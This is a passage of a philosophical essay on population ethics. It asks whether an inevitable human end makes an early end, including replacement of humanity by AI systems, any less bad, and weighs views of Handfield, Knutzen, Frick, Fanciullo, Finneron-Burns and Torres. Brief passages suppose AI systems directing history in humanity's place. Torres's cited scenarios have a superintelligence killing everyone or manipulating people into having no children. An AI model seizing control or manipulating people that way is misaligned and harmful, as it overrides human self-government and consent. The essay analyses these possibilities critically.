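Handfield thinks the most powerful reasons for prolonging the species concern the people who would otherwise be last, but he counts only the harms that come from being last. If runaway climate change brings famine and war, we have every reason to spare people from them, but that reason would be just as good if humanity were going to survive them. Prolonging the last woman's life would also prolong the species, but only incidentally, since the reason to save her is the same as the reason to save anybody. He does count the loss Lenman and Scheffler describe, when projects that depend on successors come to a halt.

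Now suppose that generation 10 is about to be the last. Its members' lives will be worth 6 if it is the last and 10 if it has successors. If the end is delayed, generation 11 may be the last and get only 6, but its members have no complaint, because they would never have existed without the delay and a life worth 6 is still worth living. So there is a reason to delay on behalf of people who exist, and no reason against it on anyone's behalf. The same will be true if generation 11 is about to be the last. Handfield says that in every possible history, reasons of this kind favour putting off the end.

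On the neutral view, we can't conclude from the benefit to generation 10 that the longer history is impersonally better. That conclusion seems to follow even if extra lives don't count, because someone gains and no one loses.

| History | Generation 10 | Generation 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the end comes now | 6 | never exists |
| B: the end comes one generation later | 10 | 6 |
| C: as B, with the two fortunes swapped | 6 | 10 |

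From an impersonal standpoint it can't matter which generation gets the 6, so B and C are equally good. But C is A with a happy generation added, and people who hold the neutral view say that adding one makes nothing better. So C is no better than A, and neither is B, even though generation 10 is better off in B. Mogensen reaches the same kind of result by a different route. He calls it "greedy", a term from the economist and philosopher John Broome, because the neutrality of the added lives cancels out whatever good or bad things come with them.

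This is probably the best argument for Lenman's impersonal claim, but it proves much more than the objector wants. Suppose that in history D the end comes now, violently, so that generation 10 gets only 1. Surely B, where generation 10 gets 10 and has successors, is better than D. Now consider history E, in which generation 10 still gets only 1 but generation 11 gets 100. B and E contain the same people, and most of us would agree that E is better, because generation 11 gains far more than generation 10 loses. So if B were better than D, E would be better than D too. But E is D with a happy generation added, so on the neutral view E is no better than D. On that view, then, B is not better than D, and a violent end is impersonally no worse than a good life with successors.

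Hardly anyone believes that. Some defenders of neutrality try to avoid this conclusion by saying that an outcome's value can depend on which other outcomes were available. Mogensen discusses Johann Frick's version of this view and objects that outcomes sometimes arise without anyone choosing between them, in which case there is no set of available options.

The eventual-end objector can sensibly give a simpler reply, that the violence in D is wrong because of what it does to the people of generation 10, whatever an impersonal ranking of histories implies. But those people also lose 4 when they lose their successors. If harm to actual people is enough to condemn the violence, it also counts against cutting off their future, though the harm is smaller. The objector needs a reason to ignore the smaller harm that isn't also a reason to ignore the larger one, and the neutral view doesn't provide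 one.

### When a later end would be worse

Handfield doesn't think that every delay is an improvement. He divides a generation's welfare into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. He writes this as

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*),

where *w*ᵢ is the welfare of generation *i*, *p*ᵢ its private goods and *s*ᵢ its shared goods, which vary with *n*, the number of generations there will ever be. In the worked example, private goods are 6 and shared goods are 4, or 0 for the last generation.

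Either kind of good can be negative. If later people lived in constant pain, their private goods would be negative. If they destroyed the great works of the past or committed terrible injustices, they might also make their ancestors' shared goods negative.

Suppose that conditions on Earth have become so bad that the next generation's private goods would be −20. If the present generation has children anyway, it gains 4, but the world is worse by 16. The present generation still has the same partial reason to continue that every earlier generation had, and its children would have that reason too. Each new generation could save the previous generation's projects at a net loss of 16, for as long as anyone could survive.

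Handfield makes only two assumptions about added lives: adding a population makes things better if everyone in it is well enough off, and worse if everyone in it is badly enough off. He adopts the first, which favours a long future, to show that even someone who accepts it should expect to welcome extinction at some point. He suspects that views on which added lives are neutral or bad deserve more credit than they usually get.

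This conflict need not worry anyone yet. It arises only when all later generations would be wretched, since ten or twenty bad generations might lead to many good ones. Handfield thinks it will almost certainly arise eventually, because no planet stays habitable forever. He accepts that people should first try to make later lives better, but says a time will come when they can't. Extinction might then be a duty, if creating wretched people harms them and it is wrong to harm innocent people for one's own benefit. He expects people to be slow to see this duty, because every generation feels its own partial reasons strongly.

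He also expects reasons that come from human achievement to weaken over time. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last defeats, even though another boxer might have been proud to fight as well as Ali did in them. A civilisation long past its best could be in Ali's position, but no one can say with any confidence that the present one is.

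This is awkward for the eventual-end objector. If an end could come too late, its date matters impersonally, even though the end is inevitable. The objector could reply that miserable lives make the world worse while happy lives don't make it better, so delaying the end could be worse but not better. Many people find that asymmetry attractive, but it commits the objector to the neutral view of happy lives, with the problems we saw in the violent history.

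### Cholbi's impersonal reasons

Lenman claims that extinction looks bad only from the perspective of a particular generation. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015), Cholbi mainly criticizes Scheffler but says that his criticism also applies to Lenman. He offers two reasons why people without the attachments Scheffler describes might still hope that humanity continues.

One of his reasons is sympathy. The last people would see their projects fail and their friends die, and would face their own deaths with unusual clarity, so anyone with enough empathy would find the prospect distressing. This is true, but it doesn't answer Lenman, because a person with equal sympathy for everyone would be just as sorry for the last people if they lived a thousand generations from now. The last generation suffers whenever the end comes, so its suffering cancels out when we compare an earlier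 end with a later one.

His other reason does answer Lenman. Cholbi borrows the philosopher Galen Strawson's idea that people differ in how they think of themselves. Some see their lives as stories running from past to future, and they may want later generations to carry the story on. Strawson says he is not like this and has little sense that his present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. People like him have no interest in having a life story, so they can't regret extinction for cutting it short. But they can think of time as a space in which good things happen, with every part equally important. They can therefore prefer a longer human history because it has room for more people and more good experiences.

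Cholbi admits that this holds only if the extra time would contain more good than bad, and he doesn't argue that people ought to think of time in this way. He does show that someone with no stake in any generation can coherently regret an early end, so Lenman is wrong if he means that only a generation's own members can. But Cholbi's reason is the 9,900 again, and a person who thinks that adding happy people is neutral can reject it. Cholbi and Lenman disagree about whether extra lives count, which is the central dispute in population ethics and remains unsettled.

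Opponents of AI succession should also be careful about relying on the 9,900. If good experiences are what matter, it is hard to see why they must be human. Mogensen notes that some people expect digital minds to contribute far more to the value of the future than biological ones, for good or ill, because they would be easy to copy. Suppose humanity ends after 10 generations and 990 generations of AI systems follow, with lives worth 12 each. The total is 96 + 990 × 12 = 11,976, well above the 9,996 of the all-human history. Nobody knows whether AI systems will have good experiences, or any. If they do have good ones, a total utilitarian who opposed succession because of the lost lives might have to support it.

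### Whether partial reasons are enough

The impersonal reasons are therefore disputed, and they may favour the successors. People alive now can be certain only that they would lose something through succession, and the objector calls this concern mere partiality.

A partial reason can be a very good one without being selfish, as when a man pulls his own daughter out of a river and not a stranger's. Handfield warns against making too much of the word. He says any observer with a minimum of benevolence would also want the last generation's projects to succeed, and that he uses "partial" mainly because these reasons have extra force for the people whose projects they are. According to a review in the New Statesman (2020), Scheffler goes further and suggests that the concerns of people now alive may be among the most powerful reasons for preventing disasters in the distant future. The review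 presents this as a way around a familiar problem. It is hard to say that we harm future people whose existence depends on our choices, and a general duty to do good doesn't seem to capture the urgency of preventing such disasters.

So the fact that some generation must be last doesn't excuse whoever makes this one the last. Somebody has to be the final victim of any disease before a cure arrives, but that is no defence for a doctor who withholds the cure. The doctor's patients would have a complaint, and so would people alive now if a company or a government brought about AI succession this century. They would lose the 4, and this wouldn't spare anyone else, because the people who would otherwise have been last would never exist. Their complaint would be weaker than a complaint about being killed, but it would hold even though humanity must end eventually.

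Partial reasons are weak or absent for people who want nothing from later generations, and these reasons fade with distance in time. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, that would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. A succession five centuries from now would mostly be a loss to people living then. They would have the same complaint, but nobody alive today could make it on their own behalf.

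The hardest cases are those where the successors would flourish. Handfield considers a future in which later people destroy our institutions and live by practices we find hateful, while enjoying their lives very much. We might then have partial reasons to want no successors but impersonal reasons to want them anyway. He thinks this unlikely because values rarely change so sharply between generations, but AI succession is one way they could. Most people think their own projects can justify refusing some sacrifices for the greater good, but few would say they justify refusing every sacrifice, however large the good. Partial reasons are probably enough to resist successors whose lives would be a little better than ours or whose capacity for experience is in doubt. It is much less clear that they are enough when the successors' lives would certainly be far better, though nobody can yet know that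 they face such a choice.

The size of the loss also depends on what the successors do. Handfield says in a footnote that his arguments concern cultural continuity more than biology. Achievements by unrelated aliens in a remote part of the universe would add nothing to our lives, but he doesn't think those who carry on our projects have to belong to our species. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog similarly argues that human extinction wouldn't make our efforts meaningless if a new species took them up. AI systems that finished our medical research and kept our music alive might preserve most of the value that present people get from their projects continuing. They couldn't do the same for collective self-government, because that project would end once they directed history in our place, however well they did it.

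## Science left unfinished: what an early end loses and a late one need not

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because humanity has unfinished long-term endeavours. The remark suggests a reason against an early end that doesn't depend on counting extra lives or on belonging to a particular generation.

In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) held that only the welfare of people who do or will exist counts. On this view, it is wrong to create someone who will be miserable, because an actual person will then suffer, but the happiness someone would have is no reason to create her. Bennett therefore couldn't defend humanity's survival by appealing to the extra happy lives it would allow. He still took what he called a "pro-humanity stand" and toyed with the idea of a duty to finish "important business", but in the end he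 treated his stand as a personal preference.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn the preference into a reason that other people might accept.

### A relay race that lasts for lifetimes

Knutzen starts from the fact that human culture accumulates. Chimpanzees live much as they did millions of years ago, so it isn't very interesting to ask what they will be like in 200 years. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one style of stone tool to the next, but Knutzen says people went from discovering cells to decoding the human genome in about 250 years. The gap was nearer 340 years, since Robert Hooke described cells in 1665, but this hardly affects the argument. Knutzen concludes that people are nowhere near the end of what they can learn. He is probably right, though fast progress could also mean that people are approaching a limit quickly.

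Knutzen calls cultural activities telic if they have a goal. Science is telic because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and people can tell when they are getting closer to it. He assumes that art has no such goal, and repeats the story that Picasso visited the cave paintings at Lascaux and said that artists had learned nothing in 12,000 years. People can sensibly ask whether to continue making art, but not whether to complete it. So art has perpetuation-value, the value of continuing something that has no natural finishing point. Science also has progress-value, the value of completing a project or coming nearer to completing it.

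Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes and has a vast number of runners. When a team wins, every runner wins, including those who ran early. In the same way, an astronomer who records the positions of the planets has a share in whatever her successors work out from them, although she will never hear about it.

Knutzen's reason for wanting science finished is impersonal, the kind of reason Lenman doubted we have, although it might sound partial. What matters is that some human beings continue the work, no matter which ones. Knutzen thinks it would be narcissistic to want science finished so that one's own work would count, because each person's contribution is so small. Someone who never did any science can still want others to finish it.

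Finishing something isn't valuable in itself. A climber has reason to reach the top if the climb is an achievement or a memorable experience, but being nearly there isn't reason enough. So Knutzen has to show that understanding nature is worth having apart from the comfort it brings. He imagines future people who discover a single theory of all the physical forces, or learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, and are no better off for it. He thinks their discovery would still be meaningful, and that he can judge this without knowing how well off they are.

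Knutzen also considers a worry about his own view. Suppose people stood in a long line holding lights that made a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody would ever see it. He agrees that this would be pointless but replies that science is different because it aims at something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. That is true, but people who think only welfare matters will say that the meaning in those lives is all the value there is. Knutzen doesn't claim to refute them, and his case rests mostly on the intuition about the theory of forces, which many people share.

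Not every project with a goal gives humanity a reason to survive until it is finished. A just world would be a great achievement, but Knutzen argues that our reasons to build one are reasons to make sure that people live justly if they continue to exist. They aren't reasons to keep humanity going, since a planet without people has no injustice on it. The philosopher Toby Ord is among those who disagree. If Knutzen is right, the slow effort to make institutions just, which people often mention alongside science, gives no such reason.

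### If the work needs 2,000 years

Some research has a planned end date. In 1879 the botanist William James Beal buried twenty bottles of seeds in Michigan to find out how long seeds can lie in the ground and still sprout. His successors now dig up a bottle about every twenty years and plan to open the last one in 2100. The experiment would be left incomplete if human history ended in 2090, but not if it ended in 2110.

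Suppose science as a whole needs another 2,000 years to finish. The figure is invented, but the same point holds for any finite figure.

| When human history ends | What happens to the project |
|---|---|
| In 100 years | It stops 1,900 years short |
| In 2,500 years | People finish it with 500 years to spare |
| In a billion years | People finish it with 999,998,000 years to spare |

The end is certain in all three cases, but humanity would lose something by ending in 100 years that it wouldn't lose by ending in 2,500. So if Knutzen is right about the value of finishing science, premise 2 of the eventual-end objection, that an inevitable end is no worse if it comes sooner, is false.

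Some generation has to be the last, so a later end only changes who suffers the loss Lenman describes. But if the end comes late enough for science to be finished, no generation suffers the loss of leaving it unfinished.

People who think that adding happy lives is neutral can accept this reason too. They can say that the extra people's discoveries make history better, even though their existence alone does not. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends a version of the neutral view in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), mentions that someone might similarly think van Gogh and Kafka made the world better through their art, however their lives went for them. A strict defender of "greedy" neutrality could reply that the neutral lives cancel this good as well. But on that view they also cancel the harm of a violent end, which hardly anyone accepts.

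Knutzen's view also gives a reason to care how long history lasts. If each generation of researchers has to build on the results of the one before, ten times as many people can't do the work in a tenth of the time. Researchers in a long history with few people might therefore finish work that those in a short, crowded one couldn't. Handfield saw no reason to prefer the long history if lives in both were equally good, but Knutzen thinks someone could reasonably choose it even if total welfare were somewhat lower.

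An objector can reply that science may never be finished, in which case every possible end would interrupt it. Knutzen admits that nobody knows how far science can go, because nature may not be fully comprehensible, at least to minds like ours. But the value of research could have an upper limit even if nobody ever reached it. Suppose that each century of research uncovers half of what was still worth knowing. After *n* centuries, the share still undiscovered is

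(1/2)ⁿ.

An end in 100 years would lose half of what is worth knowing, while an end in 2,000 years would lose about one part in a million, even though the work would still be going on. These figures assume that important discoveries become scarcer over time, which is plausible for fundamental physics but less so for history, where there is always more to study.

A more awkward reply starts from Knutzen's concession that people will keep adding new projects. If they are always halfway through something, then some project will be unfinished whenever the end comes, and the loss begins to look like Lenman's again. Knutzen can't answer that a longer history would complete more projects, because he says the value he has in mind doesn't come from having more achievements. The better answer is that people who foresaw the end could stop starting projects they couldn't finish. A late end that people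 foresee needn't leave anything important undone, but an end this century would.

### When the work is done

Once people have finished the work, this reason no longer applies. In the table, it makes no difference to science whether history ends in 2,500 years or in a billion, so for those two dates the objector is right as far as science is concerned. If people hurried, they could even finish in 300 years and die out in the century after, and Knutzen's reason would not count against their extinction.

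Knutzen accepts that if people had never taken on projects with goals, or if they one day completed them all, his view alone would imply that extinction wouldn't be bad. He grants that the view would be very implausible as a complete account and offers it as one reason among several. That is a fair defence, but anyone who thinks humanity should continue after it has finished science needs a different reason.

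### Preserving what must perish

Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a great painting or a wonder of nature may be. The right response to such a thing includes being disposed to ensure its survival, but not trying to produce as much of it as possible. This reason to preserve humanity remains after science is complete, though it can give way if future lives would be very bad. Frick wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive. He takes no position on how strong the reason is or exactly what it requires people to do.

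We can have a reason to preserve something that must perish. Otherwise we could have no reason to preserve anything, since everything perishes. Museum conservators know that paint flakes and stone wears away, and that their work only delays the loss. But the fact that a painting would have crumbled in a few thousand years doesn't excuse someone who burns it.

In a note, Frick credits the philosopher Christine Korsgaard with a qualification that might help the objector. Valuing a concert or a taste, which are fleeting by nature, doesn't seem to include wanting it to survive. Frick suggests that we savour such things and cherish things that can last a long time if we take care of them. This distinction depends on whether care can make a thing last, and with care humanity could last much longer, even if, as the objector could say, it is fleeting compared with the stars. The concert doesn't help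 the objector much anyway, because an audience that doesn't mind a concert ending would still mind if it were cut off partway through.

It is harder to tell from Frick's view how much worse an early end is than a late one. When a painting survives for 600 years instead of 500, people have treated it properly for longer, but it isn't obvious that this adds value to the world. Frick's defenders might have to say that people who let humanity die out early fail to respond properly to its value, without saying that the shorter history is worse. That would still count against anyone who chose to end human history now, but it would be less clear what was bad about an asteroid that nobody could stop.

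Knutzen makes a different objection to preservation, directed at Scheffler. If people want to keep the things they are attached to, a culture that never changed again could satisfy them. Scheffler can reply that many people are attached to projects that involve change, such as science, but this reply depends on what those people happen to care about.

Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which in turn depends on what we value about human beings. People who value the biological species and people who value its sciences and arts have reason to protect different things.

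### What we owe the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that people who made grave sacrifices for later generations would be victims of human extinction. Those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the later generations exist and have lives worth living, so anyone who fails to keep humanity going wrongs the people who made them.

Whether this helps against the eventual-end objection depends on how much future we owe the dead. If a soldier died so that children could grow up in a free country, and they did, his sacrifice seems to have already achieved its purpose. The same goes for many scientists. Johannes Kepler wrote in 1619 that his book on the harmony of the world could wait a century for a reader, and Isaac Newton was using a law of planetary motion from it within seventy years. On this view, we have already met much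 of our obligation to the dead, so it gives only a weak reason against an early end.

Kaczmarek and Beard could say instead that a sacrifice becomes more worthwhile with every further generation that benefits. Then we could never do everything we owe the dead, but failing to do the impossible wouldn't wrong them. We would wrong them only by allowing an end that we could have postponed. This would support Kaczmarek and Beard's conclusion, but it assumes that the dead have a claim on us to keep adding beneficiaries, which is harder to believe than a claim not to waste what they did. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2022), Finneron-Burns objected that "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and that the argument assumes without support that coming into existence can be a benefit.

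Knutzen is sceptical of duties to the past and doesn't rely on them. The argument from such duties is perhaps strongest when people made sacrifices for a project that is still unfinished, since nobody can say those sacrifices have already achieved their purpose. But the argument would then depend in large part on the value of the project.

### How much these values weigh

Fanciullo argues, against Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, that anyone who counts a further value besides the welfare of future people will struggle to say how much weight it has. His argument applies to progress-value too. He compares possible futures with a peaceful extinction, in which people stop having children and the last of them die in, say, 2200. Extinction is better if all future lives would be miserable, and continuing is better if they would all be barely worth living. He then changes one life at a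 time and asks at what point the answer switches.

Fanciullo uses an indefinite number of lives, but 1,000 is enough. Suppose each life is worth 1 or −1, humanity's continued existence adds a value of 100, and extinction counts as 0.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Total with the extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | −2 |

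Someone who counts only welfare will prefer extinction once the number of good lives falls to 499, while someone who adds an extra value of 100 won't prefer it until the number falls to 449. Fanciullo asks what could justify adding 100. If the extra value were 80, the preference would change just below 460 good lives, and he sees no principled way to choose between 100 and 80.

Fanciullo's opponents could say that the extra value counts only when total welfare isn't negative. But then it would determine whether extinction is worse only when total welfare was exactly zero, which is a very small role for such an important value. They could also say that some futures are neither better than extinction, worse than it, nor exactly as good, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. Fanciullo replies that they would still have to say where this rough tie ends and extinction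 becomes better.

Fanciullo's argument shows that nobody can give these values an exact weight, but that is true of most values people weigh against each other. A doctor can't say exactly how many months of life are worth a given amount of pain, yet she knows that some treatments aren't worth it. Fanciullo admits that he hasn't shown the extra value to be unreal, only that we lack a principled way to measure it. He prefers to count welfare alone because that always gives a straightforward answer, but it does so only for those willing to count the happiness of people who might never exist. The argument also gives the eventual-end objector little help, because the difficult cases are futures in which lives would be slightly bad on the whole. When future people would live well, their welfare and the extra values both favour continuing.

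Fanciullo has since softened his position. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) he separates "outright" views of humanity's extra value from "conditional" ones, on which humanity has that value only if some condition holds, such as future lives going well enough. He argues that the recent attacks are a problem for outright views but that many conditional views avoid them entirely. A conditional view could, for instance, let the extra value grow with people's welfare, so that it was large when they flourished and shrank to nothing as their lives got worse, and changing a single life would never make much difference. He thinks conditional views have their own drawbacks and still face a challenge.

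Owen Clifton criticises a related idea, that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. In the abstract of his 2025 paper, published by Queen's University, he argues that this view faces objections similar to those against utilitarianism but harder to escape. He adapts the slogan about making people happy rather than making happy people, writing that "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people". His point about dystopia seems to apply here too, since a tyrant's secret police may do a great deal of careful reasoning.

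Someone could adapt the slogan against Knutzen and say that we have reason to help scientists finish their work but not to create scientists who will finish it. That would be a good reply to the view that couples should have children to advance physics. But progress-value doesn't increase with every person who reasons. The work is under way and needs limited further effort, and ten times as many scientists would add nothing if it would get done anyway. Clifton's objection also seems weaker against Frick, who wants people to protect something that already exists. It is strongest against those who think more reasoning is always better.

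### If AI finishes the work

If AI systems did the remaining 2,000 years of research in fifty years, it wouldn't be clear whether humanity's project was complete. If the goal was only that someone should understand nature, the systems would have reached it, provided they understand anything. But if human beings were supposed to understand it, they would still have to learn the results, as students learn proofs they could never have found. Knutzen also cares about the achievement, and he writes of human beings carrying the baton, so it isn't obvious that humanity would have achieved the goal if AI systems finished the work. Astronomers still get credit for discoveries they make with telescopes, though, and people who chose the questions and used AI systems to answer them would have a good claim to credit too. That claim would weaken as the systems came to choose the questions. If the systems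 had already taken over the direction of history and then finished science alone, it would be natural to say that the human project had stopped and another project with the same goal had succeeded, unless the successors counted as human in whatever sense matters here.

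## A childless end by agreement: does consent change the wrong?

In each of four imagined histories, the last human being dies in 2200. In the first, an asteroid kills everybody that year. In the second, people everywhere agree in 2120 to have no more children, and the youngest of them die of old age eighty years later. In the third, a world government sterilises everyone in 2120 against their will, and again the youngest die of old age. In the fourth, somebody kills the whole human race in 2200.

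According to premise 3 of the eventual-end objection, AI succession changes only the date of humanity's end. In these four histories, humanity ends on the same date and with the same result. If one end could be worse than another only by coming sooner, all four would be equally bad, which almost nobody would accept.

| How the end comes | Cuts lives short | Takes away the choice to have children | Someone does it to others |
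|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreed childlessness | No | No | No |
| Compulsory sterilisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mass killing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An asteroid and a killer could cause exactly the same deaths, but the killer also wrongs the people who die. With the asteroid, nobody wrongs them unless a government could have deflected it and didn't bother. Agreed childlessness and compulsory sterilisation would shrink the population at the same rate, and the last person would die in the same year. The two cases would differ only in whether people agreed, and in the misery of those who didn't.

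Agreement doesn't remove every loss. The people who choose a childless end still give up whatever depended on successors, though they do so knowingly. The last babies, born just before 2120, didn't choose it, and they will grow old with nobody younger to look after them. Even Benatar, who opposes having children, allows that having some more might be justified so that the population could shrink in stages, because he worries about the last people.

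The agreement would also have to be nearly unanimous. Estimates of the smallest population that could keep the species going run from about 150 people to about 40,000. Even the higher figure is one person in 200,000 out of 8 billion. If that many people settled together and went on having children, humanity would survive. Anyone determined to end humanity would have to sterilise them by force, and the end would no longer be by agreement.

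### Who could complain

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, uses T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle must come from individuals and concern what it would do to them. Nobody can object on behalf of the universe, or by adding up the welfare of many people.

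She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two, because they happen to particular people. A person who never exists has no position from which to object, and the value of civilisation isn't any particular person's complaint.

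This separates the four histories fairly clearly. Everyone could reject a principle that permitted mass killing. Sterilisation kills nobody, but people who wanted children could reject a principle that allowed it, and so could anyone who would fall into despair like that in *The Children of Men*. An asteroid isn't an agent, so only people who failed to stop it could be at fault. If people all choose childlessness and nobody suffers anything against their will, on her account nobody could reject a principle that allowed it, and the extinction isn't wrong.

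The last babies pose a problem for this verdict. A woman born in 2119 could reasonably complain about a lonely old age she never agreed to. But the only complete remedy would be for other people to have children they didn't want, and the last of those children would have the same complaint. The people who make the agreement more plausibly owe her good care, perhaps from machines, than successors.

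Finneron-Burns and Frick conclude that preventing merely possible people from existing is no part of what makes extinction wrong. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to what they assume about such people in reaching that conclusion. But if possible people did have complaints, they would have them against every couple who stopped at two children, which is hard to believe. Someone could reply that the complaints exist but the couple's own reasons easily outweigh them. They would then need to explain why the complaints outweigh people's reasons when everyone stops having children at once.

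Kaczmarek and Beard apply their argument about past sacrifices even to a unanimous decision to end humanity. If the dead have a claim against that decision, the living can't waive it by consenting.

### Killing someone who will die anyway

If murder were wrong only because it deprives the victim of time, it would be less wrong the less time she had left, and killing her on her deathbed would hardly be wrong at all.

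The law doesn't treat a killing as less of a murder because the victim had little time left. At the trial of the English doctor John Bodkin Adams in 1957, the judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that cutting a life short by weeks or months was just as much murder as cutting it short by years. (The jury acquitted Adams.) In *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, Karhu quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that most people think the murder of a "depressive handicapped octogenarian misanthrope" as heinous as any other. Under what McMahan calls the Equal Wrongness Thesis, the strength of the objection to killing a person doesn't vary with how much she loses by dying.

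It helps to write the wrong of a killing as a sum,

*W*(*t*) = *L*(*t*) + *C*,

where *t* is the time the victim had left, *L* is the part of the wrong that depends on the time lost, and *C* is the part that comes from doing it without her consent. Suppose that each lost year counts for 1 and that acting without consent counts for 50. The figures are invented, but they show how the views come apart.

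| Time the victim had left | Only lost time counts | Only consent counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 year | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1 day | 0.003 | 50 | 50.003 |

As the time lost shrinks, *L* approaches zero and *C* stays the same. That fits Devlin's jury direction and how people ordinarily react to a nurse who kills a dying patient to free the bed.

*C* may also shrink a little as the time left to live gets shorter, but it doesn't seem to shrink in proportion. Consent matters because people have authority over their own lives, and a woman with a day to live has only a day left to have authority over. Similarly, moving into a stranger's flat on the last day of her lease is a smaller intrusion than moving in on the first. But a dying woman's last day may contain decisions that matter a great deal to her, such as who is with her and whether she accepts more morphine.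 Most people's intuitions are probably unreliable in the extreme case where the killer's bullet and the fatal heart attack arrive in the same second.

Philosophers disagree about where *C* comes from. In *The Wrongness of Killing*, Ebert (2016) argues that all the main explanations fail, both those that appeal to the harm killing does and those that appeal to respect for the victim's personhood or dignity. He says harm-based accounts supply too many moral reasons to kill. The conviction that killing a dying person is wrong seems much firmer than any theory of why it is wrong.

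In the same sum for the end of humanity, if premise 2 is true and an inevitable end is no worse for coming sooner, *L* is zero for human history but *C* stays the same. If an asteroid were going to wipe out everyone in 2201, a government that sterilised the world in 2120, bringing the end forward by one year, would still have done something terrible to billions of people. The victims would be the people who were sterilised, so this doesn't depend on whether a species can be wronged.

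Nobody is forced into an agreed end, so *C* is zero, or close to it once we allow for the last babies. Any remaining objection must rest on the time humanity loses, which doesn't matter if premise 2 is true. The eventual-end objection is therefore strongest against someone who objects to a peaceful, freely chosen end, and much weaker against someone who objects to a forced one.

### Going extinct and being extinct

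The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, much as other philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. A person might dread the pain of dying without minding the thought of no longer existing. Similarly, someone might object to how humanity ended but not to a world without people.

Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, art or science that will never exist. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, for example because it would end human misery or spare other species. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing people to bring about extinction, though the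 environmentalist group Gaia Liberation Front has recommended doing so with engineered diseases.

In a 2025 paper, Torres applies these views to an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. Torres is sceptical that such a system will destroy humanity but asks how bad it would be if one did. In one scenario, the system kills everyone over a week. In another, it kills everyone instantly and painlessly. In a third, it persuades people that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years.

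An equivalence theorist thinks the week of killing would be appalling. Whether the painless version is bad depends on whether death can harm people who never notice it coming, which Epicurus denied. An equivalence theorist has no objection to the end reached by persuasion if the arguments against having children were good and nobody was coerced. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and insists that it still gives strong reason to prevent catastrophes, since the deaths of more than 8 billion people would be worse than anyone can imagine.

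Further-loss theorists think all three endings are very bad, and many think the lost future matters far more than even the most horrible way of dying out. But those who count AI systems of comparable moral status as our descendants may say that humanity hasn't gone extinct if such systems replace us, though they can still call the killing a horrible catastrophe. Pro-extinctionists would welcome the persuaded ending. Most would condemn the violent one but still think the world better off afterward.

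The scenario in which people are persuaded to have no more children depends heavily on nobody being coerced. Torres imagines a system with a superhuman ability to manipulate people, and it would be difficult to tell whether those who listened to it had agreed or merely given in. Even when the persuaders are human, it is hard to say what a whole people would have to know and do for its consent to count.

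Torres mostly asks whether extinction would be good or bad and leaves aside whether bringing it about would be right or wrong. The distinction matters for compulsory sterilisation. If nobody suffered or died early as a result, nothing about it would be bad on an equivalence view of the kind Torres describes. Finneron-Burns can still say that it is wrong if it damages the interests of people who wanted children.

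### What ordinary people judge

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would end human history.

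Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on members of the public, using 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. They randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain to one of five versions of the question, then did the same with 855 Americans. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and total loss last then said whether the step from nothing to 80 per cent was bigger than the step from 80 to 100. The figures below show the share who thought the second step was bigger, which the researchers call finding extinction uniquely bad.

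| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) |
| It kills zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) |
| It makes people sterile | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) |

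As Parfit expected, only a minority found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed people. In Britain the share doubled when the catastrophe sterilised them instead. The researchers suggest that people feel strongly for the victims of a massacre and so think mostly about the deaths, most of which would already occur if 80 per cent of people were killed. When nobody dies, people more easily notice the loss of the future. This is plausible, but the American result was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059), so the effect of sterilisation is less certain than that of the reminder or the utopia.

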